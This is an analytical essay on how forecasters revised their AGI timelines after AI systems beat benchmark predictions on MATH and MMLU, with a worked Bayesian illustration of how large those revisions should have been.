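Soon after Minerva appeared, Barnett put his chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 deadline and 25% for 2030, which gave both bets an expected value of zero for him. But he moved his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) only a few years earlier. He took Minerva's score mostly as evidence that MATH was easy. The old record came from a version of GPT-2, so he wasn't surprised that it had been so low.

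Someone on the other side of the bet replied that Barnett should shorten his timeline much more. This opponent agreed that Minerva's better prompts and cleaner data had mostly brought out ability that existing models already had, but argued that a person who learns that models are further along than he thought should usually expect them to reach later milestones sooner too. Barnett answered that he had no reason to update much if he already believed language models could do simple plug-and-chug problems. The opponent offered a second bet at the same odds, with something else in place of MATH. Barnett declined because he knew of no good replacement and felt he had been too careless the first time.

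Barnett's position depended on his assessment of existing models, and within five months he decided that assessment was wrong. In *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022), published in December, he gave a median of 2047 for transformative AI and a most likely date of around 2035. By "transformative" he meant growth in the world economy of more than 30% a year, or something comparably significant. He later said that his median for AI that radically changes human life had been about 2070 two years earlier, so he attributed only a small part of the total change, a few years, to Minerva.

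His reasons, in order, were:

1. Language models were closer to reliable reasoning over many steps than he had believed.
2. A forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037.
3. AI might speed up its own development.
4. Scaling up worked better than he had thought, and companies might soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training.
5. Almost everyone else was moving toward shorter timelines.
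6. Regulation might delay AI by 3 to 10 years, where he had previously imagined 20.

Neither MATH nor MMLU is on the list. The top reason concerns an ability that Minerva had shown on MATH, but Barnett credited his own use of language models, especially ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released days earlier. He wrote that ChatGPT had changed his mind more than almost any other language model result, but that the change reflected his "own prior state of ignorance" rather than major new abilities in the model. His opponent had made much the same argument in July.

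#### Conceding early

Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He didn't think he had lost yet, but he expected to, and he thought any win would probably be on a technicality. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in every subject, so the average didn't settle whether GPT-4 had met that condition. Besiroglu conceded on December 23, 2023.

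Both men seem to have been right to concede. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on MATH in September 2024, and AI systems won Olympiad gold in July 2025, so AI had apparently met two of the seven conditions more than five months before the first deadline. About three years after the bet began, a reader noted that AI had met the mathematics and benchmark conditions, but not the ones about dishes and driving.

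In his review, Barnett mostly blamed the conditions. For example, programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct, and most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. He thought anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have seen that his predictions were poor, though it is much easier to call a target weak once a model has nearly reached it. One reader disagreed about MMLU, pointing out that 80% was a demanding target because untrained people and GPT-3 had both scored far below it.

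Another reader argued that such an early concession should move Barnett's timeline to between 2025 and 2029, the period named in the original alarm. Barnett replied that people meant different things by AGI. If AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025. If it meant radically transforming human life, 2047 still seemed right to him, because regulation or war could cause long delays. He had moved the first date by 5 years and the second by 23 in response to the same evidence.

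### Cotra's seven reasons

Cotra published her revision in August 2022, about a month after the first Hypermind results. Her 2020 report on AI timelines put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%, with a median of about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she raised the 2036 probability to 35% and moved her median to about 2040. This tripled the odds for 2036, a larger change than Lifland's.

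She gave seven reasons for the move, roughly in order of importance, and surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks came sixth. The most important was a lower bar for what counted as transformative. She had previously pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the rest would soon follow. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, for example, AI systems that first made the field ten times as fast would cut that to one year. Part of her ten-year shift therefore came from forecasting an earlier event and didn't depend on how fast AI was improving.

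Her next three reasons were also about how to forecast AI. She came to think that AI could automate AI research without first learning new skills as efficiently as people do, gave more weight to simply scaling up language models, and expected early commercial success to attract more investment in research. Her fifth reason was that deep learning had kept improving with scale when it could have stalled. Her last reason, listed after the benchmarks, was that her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 had been almost ten times too low.

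If the order is right, the sixth reason accounts for at most a sixth of the total push toward earlier dates. That is less than two years of her ten-year shift, or slightly more because her reasons for longer timelines canceled part of the push. This estimate is rough because reasons can reinforce one another.

Benchmarks had little influence on Cotra partly because her method made no clear predictions about them. It started from estimates of how much computation the brain does. To forecast the next year or two with it, she would have had to ask how well a mouse could write code if people had bred mice for coding over thousands of years. She had formed no expectation about Minerva's score, so the result could not contradict one. She was "pretty unsure" how much weight to give the benchmark results and thought it might be more than she had given them.

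Cotra also described pressures on her judgment. A large change to her timelines would make her earlier views look less reasonable, which could lead her to update too slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short. She didn't know how to correct for either pressure.

### Samotsvety's revised estimates

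Samotsvety's forecasters, who had also underestimated progress on MATH, revised their AGI timeline at a meeting on January 21, 2023. They defined AGI as a system that can pass for a highly knowledgeable person who has experts to consult, even when judges try hard to expose it. Samotsvety (2023) reports an average probability of AGI of 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, and an average median date of 2041.

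The group's previous public estimate was 32% by late 2042. Linear interpolation between its new figures gives about 50% for that date, so the odds roughly doubled, as Lifland's had for 2036. Lifland contributed to the exercise, so the two changes are not independent. The eight forecasters' individual medians ranged from 2034 to 2060.

The group explained the change without mentioning MATH, MMLU or any other benchmark. Its members said they had thought about the subject for longer and relied more on imagining AI progress year by year, and less on general rules for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. They also cited the large amount of time they had spent using the latest AI systems, and Microsoft's talks about investing billions more in OpenAI. Like Barnett, they seem to have learned more from using the models than from reading their scores. The missed benchmark forecasts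 may also have influenced them, but the document doesn't show whether they did.

### Metaculus before and after Minerva

Metaculus users moved their AGI dates a long way in 2022, but most of the movement came too early for Minerva to explain it. The site has one question about "weakly general" AI and another with stricter requirements. New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) recorded these medians, apparently for the easier question:

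| Date of reading | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| April 21, 2022 | January 30, 2032 |
| June 19, 2022 | January 9, 2029 |
| June 22, 2022 | March 5, 2029 |
| July 3, 2022 | March 21, 2029 |
| December 9, 2022 | October 30, 2027 |

The median moved three years earlier in the two months before mid-June. In the days after Minerva's release at the end of June, it was slightly later than before. Unpaid forecasters may have needed more than a few days to respond, and Minerva may have contributed to the change by December. But ChatGPT, which came out between the last two readings, may have contributed too.

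MMLU could have had some influence earlier. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) discusses a drop in April, shortly after DeepMind published Chinchilla's record score. One commenter attributed the drop to a surge of attention after several new AI papers and could not tell whether it reflected careful thought or panic. Another asked whether the existing forecasters had changed their minds or new ones with shorter timelines had joined, which could have lowered the median even if nobody changed their mind.

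Metaculus users also failed to predict how far the site's AGI dates would move. In *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect* (2020), they predicted what AGI date the site's best forecasters would give on that day. When the question closed in April 2022, the median prediction was May 2035, with half the probability between 2031 and 2040. The forecasters actually gave June 2030. Minerva had been public for only a day or two by then, so earlier events probably caused the difference.

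The median forecast on the stricter question moved in the opposite direction that summer, from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September. By the end of October it was 2040, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. If the benchmark results made the median earlier, other factors outweighed them.

Forecasts changed more clearly by March 24, 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release. Leong (2023) reported that day, in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, that users expected weak AGI in a little over two years and the stricter kind in about ten. The date for the stricter question had therefore moved from about 2040 to about 2033 in five months. GPT-4 had just set the MMLU record, but anyone could also try it, and millions of people had been using ChatGPT, so the forecasts don't show how much of the seven-year shift came from the scores.

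### Where they stood in 2025 and 2026

By mid-2025, the stricter Metaculus date was July 2033, almost exactly where it had been after GPT-4. The date for weak AGI had moved back to February 2027. Individuals changed their views more, especially Lifland. The AI Futures Project lists his later revisions and the reasons he gave for them.

| Date | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
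| July 2022 | 2050 | Surprise at MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably fast progress such as GPT-4, and perhaps more thought about Cotra's update |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a forecasting model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two finished versions of the model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Partly corrections to the model |
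| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that both timelines became only slightly shorter in August.

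The latest change was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on November 10 that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. They based the change on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, so the evidence for such a large change was quite uncertain.

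Barnett and Besiroglu bet against short timelines in 2022, but both favored them by 2025. In a debate described in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett argued for the shorter timeline, with a median between 2035 and 2040 for US economic growth above 5% a year. This threshold is much lower than the 30% worldwide growth he had predicted for 2047, so the earlier date doesn't prove that he changed his mind again.

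Besiroglu's 2025 bet with Litt on AI mathematics papers also points toward faster progress, although at 3:1 odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. By February 2026 Litt expected to lose (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). Cotra's predictions for 2026 were about particular tasks, so her review of them gives no new date for transformative AI.

### Were the first updates too small?

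Later forecasts can't settle this, because they may be wrong too. If transformative AI arrives in 2045, Lifland's 2022 median of 2050 will have been more accurate than almost every forecast he has published since.

The best evidence that people moved too little in 2022 is that two of them later moved further, partly because of things they could have learned that summer. Barnett's December revision was largely about abilities he believed GPT-3 already had. Lifland thinks his 12-year move by January 2024 may have come partly from Cotra's arguments, which she published in August 2022. But his change also reflected GPT-4, which he could not have used in 2022, and he says he no longer remembers exactly why he moved.

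Lifland also moved his timelines earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If moves in either direction were equally likely each time, five moves earlier in a row would happen about 3% of the time. That figure is too low, because some of the revisions shared a cause. For example, the same model was behind the December 2024 and April 2025 revisions. He then moved his median to a date four years later during 2025, though it stayed well before 2050.

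The changes in people's timelines are not separate pieces of evidence. Barnett moved partly because others had, Lifland cited both Kokotajlo and Cotra, and Samotsvety's discussion included Lifland. Changes were also linked in November 2026, when METR's estimate led many people to reconsider at once. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes new predictions from Christiano, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others, but also mentions many skeptics.

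People who change their minds are also more likely to write about it than people who don't. Ege Erdil, Barnett's opponent in the podcast debate, knew the benchmark record well and still had a median of about 2055 to 2060 for 5% growth. He thought mathematics and coding were easier for AI than common sense and routine physical work. Kokotajlo, who already expected AGI by 2029 when the Hypermind contest began, needed a much smaller revision than Lifland. By the end of 2022 his median was 2027, and in January 2026 it was December 2030.

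Cotra's update may be the first we can properly test. In 2022 she gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, and her less demanding threshold for it was the automation of most AI research. The superhuman researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 would meet that threshold. If they are right, her first update was probably too small, though events with a 15% chance should still happen about one time in seven.

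## How large a change of timeline did the misses justify?

Most people who revised their timelines after 2022 did so by intuition. Whether a ten-year revision like Lifland's was reasonable depends on why the forecasts were too low, because some explanations imply much more about the coming decades than others.

### What a miss can be evidence for

A score can exceed a forecast for at least four reasons, and each affects a timeline differently:

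- **Faster progress in general.** AI is improving faster than the forecaster assumed, on other tasks as well as on the test. This brings transformative AI closer.
- **An easier test.** The problems took less ability than the forecaster supposed, as Barnett concluded about MATH. The timeline should hardly move.
- **Ability that nobody had measured.** Existing models could already do more than their published scores suggested. AI is therefore further along than the forecaster thought, but its later progress need not be any faster.
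- **Unreliable forecasters.** The people or methods behind the forecast know less than they believed. Their timelines deserve less confidence, in both directions.

All four probably contributed to the MATH miss in 2022. Many of the problems were routine, and OpenAI's davinci-002 could score 19.1% before anyone published a result above 6.9%. The MMLU miss in 2023 is better evidence of general progress, because GPT-4 set that record without any method aimed at the test, and researchers had by then been testing other models on it for over two years.

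Learning that forecasters are unreliable can matter a great deal even if it doesn't change the median. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster's median for transformative AI is 2060, 38 years away, and that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. The chance that transformative AI arrives by 2036 is then about 11%, and the chance that it arrives after 2100 is about 18%. If the forecaster loses confidence and raises the standard deviation to 1.1 but keeps the same median, those chances become 18% and 26%.

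So doubt about forecasters could by itself explain most of a change like the one in Lifland's probability for 2036, which rose from a little over 10% to about 20%, but not why his median also moved.

### A one-off jump or a faster rate

Minerva reached 50.3% on MATH about 2.9 years before the forecasters expected. If AI in general had jumped ahead by that amount and then continued at the expected pace, every later date would come 2.9 years earlier, so a one-off jump of this size could move a median of 2060 no earlier than 2057.

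A faster rate shortens all the remaining time in proportion. If AI progresses twice as fast as expected, a median of 2060 moves to 2041, because the 38 years remaining in 2022 become 19. If the whole 3.9-fold ratio on MATH applied to AI in general, less than ten years would remain. The choice between the two readings therefore matters most to people with long timelines. For someone whose median in 2022 was 2030, doubling the rate moves it only four years earlier, not much more than the jump would.

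If the misses came from a one-off jump, the lead over the forecasters' schedule should stay the same afterwards, whereas a faster rate of progress should make it keep growing. On MATH, the lead grew to a little over three years by mid-2023. In September 2024, OpenAI reported a score of about 95% for o1. Progress at the forecasters' average pace in log-odds would have reached that score around the summer of 2029, so the lead had grown to almost five years.

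Progress on MATH between Minerva and o1 was therefore nearly twice as fast as the forecasters' average pace. This suggests that both readings are partly right. Some of the first-year gain came from steps that researchers could take only once, such as introducing majority voting, but later progress was also much faster than forecast.

The forecasts made in July 2022 provide a second test, because forecasters had interpreted the miss differently. Hypermind participants expected about the same yearly gain as before, which treats the miss as a one-off jump, while Steinhardt expected a larger yearly gain. The results in *AI forecasting two years in* supported Steinhardt's interpretation.

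Later forecasts also support a faster rate of progress. Participants in the AI Digest survey expected rapid gains in 2025, and they overestimated some benchmark results and underestimated others. That would be hard to explain if progress had returned to the pace people assumed in 2021. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra found AI ahead of even her own recent forecasts.

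A faster rate of progress should count in full only for as long as its causes are likely to last. This evidence covers about five years, which is short compared with the 38 years between 2022 and a forecast date of 2060. Part of the speed came from rapidly rising spending, which cannot grow at that pace for decades. If AI progressed at twice the expected pace throughout, the 2060 date would move to 2041. If it returned to the expected pace in 2032, it would have made 20 years of expected progress by then and would need another 18 years, so the date would be 2050.

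#### How surveyed researchers moved

Two surveys of AI researchers, run by Grace's team in 2022 and 2023, offer a rough check on which reading people used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, compares their results. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

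The changes in the researchers' two dates fit a rate of progress about 1.5 times as fast better than they fit a one-off jump. Measured from 2022, the first wait fell from 38 years to 25 and the second from 142 to 94, both reductions of about 34%. If the researchers had believed in a one-off jump, both dates should have moved by about the same number of years, but they moved by 13 and 48.

The match may be a coincidence. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys, so the benchmark misses were only part of what respondents had learned. Sarma and colleagues also note that question wording can shift these estimates by ten to fifteen years, which is as large as the change in the earlier date.

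### An illustration with numbers

A Bayesian calculation starts with a forecaster's beliefs before the results and updates them according to how informative the results are. The example below uses guesses as inputs and is meant only to show which inputs matter.

Measured from GPT-3's score, the gain in log-odds in the first year was 3.9 times the predicted gain on MATH and 1.8 times the predicted gain on MMLU. The natural logarithms of these ratios, before rounding, are about 1.36 and 0.61. On this scale, zero means progress was as fast as predicted, and twice as fast and half as fast are equally far from zero.

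We can assume that each logarithm is the sum of a general factor and noise specific to the test. The general factor measures how much faster AI is improving overall. The noise includes the effects of easy problems, unmeasured ability, the timing of papers and anything the forecasters misunderstood about the benchmark.

The forecaster needs two standard deviations:

- For the general factor, 0.3. Before the results, the forecaster gives about two chances in three that AI as a whole will progress between 0.74 and 1.35 times as fast as expected.
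- For the noise, 0.8. For reasons of its own, a test can easily improve 2.2 times too fast or too slowly.

The calculation then has four steps:

1. The average of 1.36 and 0.61 is 0.985.
2. The weight on that average is the variance of the general factor divided by itself plus half the variance of the noise, since averaging two tests halves the noise. This gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.32) = 0.22.
3. The new estimate of the general factor is 0.22 × 0.985 = 0.216, and e^0.216 = 1.24. AI in general is progressing about 24% faster than expected.
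4. The remaining 38 years shrink to 38 / 1.24 = 30.6, and the median moves from 2060 to about 2053.

Two tests that improved about four times and twice as fast as predicted thus justify only a 24% increase in general speed, because the forecaster considered large test-specific surprises quite likely. Other assumptions give other dates:

| Change to the assumptions | Weight on the results | General speed | Median |
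|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 1.24 | 2053 |
| Noise of 0.3 instead of 0.8 | 67% | 1.93 | 2042 |
| Both tests count as one observation | 12% | 1.13 | 2056 |
| General factor of 0.5 instead of 0.3 | 44% | 1.54 | 2047 |
| MMLU gain counted from 48.9% | 22% | 1.27 | 2052 |
| Two vision tests added, as exactly on schedule | 36% | 1.19 | 2054 |
| Second-year results added | 36% | 1.40 | 2049 |

The median depends far more on the size of the noise relative to the general factor than on the exact size of the misses. Changing the noise moves it by eleven years, while using the fairer MMLU baseline moves it by one.

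A noise level of 0.3 is hard to defend because, under that assumption, the chance of a result as high as the one on MATH was less than one in a thousand. With noise of 0.8, the chance was about one in 18. The four yearly results on MATH and MMLU have logarithms of 1.36, 0.61, 0.31 and 1.45, with a standard deviation of about 0.56. Using that as the noise for the first-year calculation would put the median at 2048 or 2049.

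However, that scatter does not include any error that both tests share. If the forecasters misjudged language models in particular, both logarithms would be too high for the same reason, and averaging them would not correct the error. In the extreme case, the two tests count as one observation, which moves the median to 2056. The second-year results have a similar problem, because a test that turned out easier than expected in 2022 was still easier than expected in 2023.

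Using only MATH and MMLU also selects the two forecasts that failed. The contest's forecasts for its two vision tests had much smaller errors. Counting both vision tests as exactly on schedule changes the answer by only a year. This favors the faster-progress view, because adversarial CIFAR-10 improved less than predicted.

The results are quite uncertain even with the same assumptions. The general factor still has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the chance is roughly one in five that AI as a whole was progressing no faster than the forecaster had expected. If the 24% increase lasted only ten years, it would save 2.4 years and put the median at 2058.

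#### What the calculation leaves out

Taking the logarithm of the gain fails when a record does not improve, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The gain on MATH would have been zero if Google had released Minerva two days later. A serious version of the calculation would need to model when researchers publish as well as how quickly their systems improve.

A deeper objection is that benchmark scores may only rank models, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues. A higher score suggests a better model, but a small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If so, "3.9 times as fast" describes log-odds on MATH and is only weak evidence of how fast ability grew. Log-odds are a reasonable choice, but a different scale would give different ratios and a different date.

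Some evidence supports a general factor. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks, which range from cybersecurity to everyday computer use, rise and fall together across models, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. But all five test computer tasks that a program can grade.

Evidence from a wider range of tasks gives less support for a large general factor. According to Planned Obsolescence, progress on language and programming was faster than AI experts had predicted in 2016, while progress on games and robotics was slower. Someone who thinks transformative AI must include capable robots should therefore use a smaller general factor, or a larger noise term, than someone who thinks automating AI research would be enough.

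Lifland's move from 2060 to 2050 corresponds to a 36% increase in speed. That is more than the 24% in the illustration but well within what reasonable assumptions allow. He also had reasons besides the benchmarks. Justifying a move as small as one or two years, or as large as twenty, would require much stronger opinions about how informative the tests were.

### Methods that forecasters have published

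Nobody seems to have published a formal Bayesian estimate of how much the MATH and MMLU misses should shift the expected date of transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasting of advanced AI as immature, partly because few forecasts have resolved, which makes it hard to tell which methods work.

The nearest equivalent comes from the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 its forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They then stretched the remaining schedule in proportion:

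- From April 2025 to the start of 2027 is 1.75 years. At 65% of the pace this takes 1.75 / 0.65 = 2.7 years, until late 2027.
- From April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 2.75 years, which becomes 4.2 years, until mid-2029.

This applies the faster-rate reading to progress that was slower than predicted. But the forecasters expected slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, so they did not assume that the 65% would last. Adjusting for the slower growth moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

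The result also depended on how the forecasters averaged. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the forecasters preferred to average by category. The illustration involves a similar choice about whether to count two related tests as one observation or two.

Lifland and colleagues also faced the problem of separating a one-time shift from a change in rate. One of their worst results was for how much AI speeds up AI research, partly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the scenario's starting date. They concede that "pace" describes this kind of error less naturally. The lower estimate means that the world started behind the scenario's schedule, but it does not show that the world was falling further behind.

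In August 2026 they put the pace at 70% to 90%. At 75%, AI would become able to replace a leading company's software engineers in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This comparison led Kokotajlo to shift his own forecast earlier by only one month, because three other methods had already given him similar dates. His small adjustment illustrates how little one more piece of evidence should count when a forecaster already has several.

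#### Choosing a measure with a known endpoint

Lifland and colleagues also set out a formula that avoids one weakness of MATH and MMLU. It uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI could replace the engineers. The uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so these guesses imply that AI could replace the engineers in the spring of 2028.

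The formula needs an endpoint. People can at least argue about what uplift would correspond to replacing engineers, but no one can name the MATH score at which AI becomes transformative. A faster rise on MATH can therefore change a forecaster's estimate of how fast AI is progressing, but not of how far it still has to go.

Task length, another common measure, falls between the two. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expected the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. He treated progress in 2025, which was on or slightly above the trend, as evidence that fast progress would continue. But he thought the measure would mean little once AI could reliably do month-long tasks, so it also has no clear endpoint.

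### Do errors in one direction predict more of them?

Lifland's reader suggested a simpler argument that needs none of this modeling: if forecasts have all been wrong in one direction, that may be a reason to expect more errors in that direction. Lifland was more cautious because he had few results to go on and forecasts on earlier Metaculus questions had tended to err in the opposite direction.

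The reader was right to raise their benchmark forecasts. Someone whose forecasts keep coming in too low should raise them until the next result is about equally likely to be above or below the forecast, as Steinhardt did in July 2022.

It is less clear whether the same correction applies to the date of transformative AI. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, the analysis Lifland cited, contains some evidence on forecasts of dates, which are more like a timeline than forecasts of scores are. Of seven AI milestones that had happened, six had come earlier than Metaculus users' median date. This is weaker evidence for shortening timelines than it appears, because it is mostly a selection effect. Many of the questions were about distant events, and only those that came early had happened by the time of the analysis.

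Dillon therefore also counted the milestones that had not happened. He sorted all 41 by the probability users had given to their happening by the time of his analysis:

| Probability of happening by then | Milestones | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |

Even at the bottom of each range, users expected 5.75 of the first 11 milestones to happen, and four did. So the date forecasts were, if anything, slightly too early. These results support Lifland's caution, though the sample is tiny and one milestone that users considered likely may have happened without the question being settled.

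Prieto's later data suggest that both men were partly right, because forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and paper counts, and the difference was too large to plausibly be chance. The argument from repeated errors then depends on whether transformative AI behaves more like a benchmark or more like the other measures. Transformative AI is defined by its large effect on the world, which would make it more like the other measures. But forecasters also badly underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2025, so this is no longer clear.

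#### What a run of updates shows

Under a related principle, conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Anyone who expects to shorten their AI timeline after seeing next year's models should shorten it now.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this idea to people who became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4. Their reaction makes sense if they had not expected AI to improve so much so soon, but if they had, seeing it happen should have changed little. By the same reasoning, someone who still believed the 2021 forecasts had a good reason to shorten their timeline after the 2023 MATH record, but Steinhardt had almost none, because the result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast.

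The principle rules out only a predictable average change, though it is often stated as a rule that forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next update. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* defends people whose beliefs drift slowly in one direction. Such a drift can be reasonable. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance. Each year there is a 95% chance of mildly encouraging news, which raises this by one point, and a 5% chance of bad news, which lowers it by 19 points. The expected change is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0, even though the news will usually be encouraging.

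For timelines, the predictable drift should be toward later dates. Each year without transformative AI rules out the earliest dates, which moves the forecast slightly later. A forecaster should therefore expect many small moves later and a few large moves earlier. Lifland's series of moves to earlier dates is harder to explain as ordinary drift. It suggests either that he had been underreacting or that AI progress surprised him several times, and the record of those years gives some support to both.

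A shift in a median forecast proves little by itself. One commenter on Metaculus's AGI question gave an 80% chance that its median date would move five years earlier at some point in the following three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years later in the same period. Both predictions could come true because the median is so volatile.

#### Falling back on general rates of progress

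The same reader also concluded that if detailed theories of how AI will develop keep failing, forecasters should rely more on how long technological progress usually takes. He had put together a rough set of cases in which people solved major technical challenges, and thought it suggested a median wait of about 35 years. He would shorten that somewhat because machine learning was moving quickly.

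Thirty-five years from 2022 is 2057, later than the 2050 Lifland had already adopted, so relying on general rates would have lengthened his timeline before any adjustment for fast progress. Lifland found the approach generally reasonable but said it was hard to react without seeing the data.

Some published forecasts use this approach. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that relies on comparable past cases and Bayesian reasoning instead of a detailed model of AI development. The simplest calculation of this kind, Laplace's rule of succession, uses only the number of years people have tried and failed to build AGI. If people started in 1956, they had failed for 66 years by 2022, and the rule gives an even chance of success by 2089.

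No score on MATH could change that date. This makes the method stable, but it also discards the main lesson of the misses, that one particular technology was improving unusually fast. Failed forecasts are a good reason to give general rates some weight alongside a detailed view, but not to ignore the direction of their errors.

### Did accurate forecasters hold different views of the long run?

If short-run results tell us anything about the long run, XPT participants who forecast the near future well might be expected to lean toward a particular view of the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations were all close to zero and that none were statistically significant.

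This result makes it hard to settle the argument about AI by asking who has the best forecasting record. It is weaker evidence against updating on the benchmarks, because the institute measured beliefs about risk, and someone can expect AI soon without expecting a catastrophe. Also, only four of the 38 questions were about AI test results, and many of the others rewarded predicting little change, which would have hurt a forecaster on MATH. The main groups also differed very little in accuracy, which left less variation to correlate with anything else.

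On AI alone, the experts had a better short-run record than the superforecasters, and they also expected AGI sooner. They gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%. But this compares only two groups, and the experts' general optimism about technology could explain both their better record and their earlier AGI forecasts.

The tournament also shows that people can accept a benchmark miss without changing their larger views. The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts after Minerva. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side toward the other on existential threats, and AI was one of their main disagreements.

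The AI Digest survey suggests why this can be reasonable. Participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 gave higher forecasts for benchmarks such as FrontierMath, but were no more accurate than the rest. As Epoch AI points out, people can have long timelines either because they expect slow benchmark progress or because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of the progress that matters. The 2022 and 2023 results gave the first group a strong reason to change their minds, but people in the second group, such as Erdil, could have predicted every score correctly and kept the same timeline.
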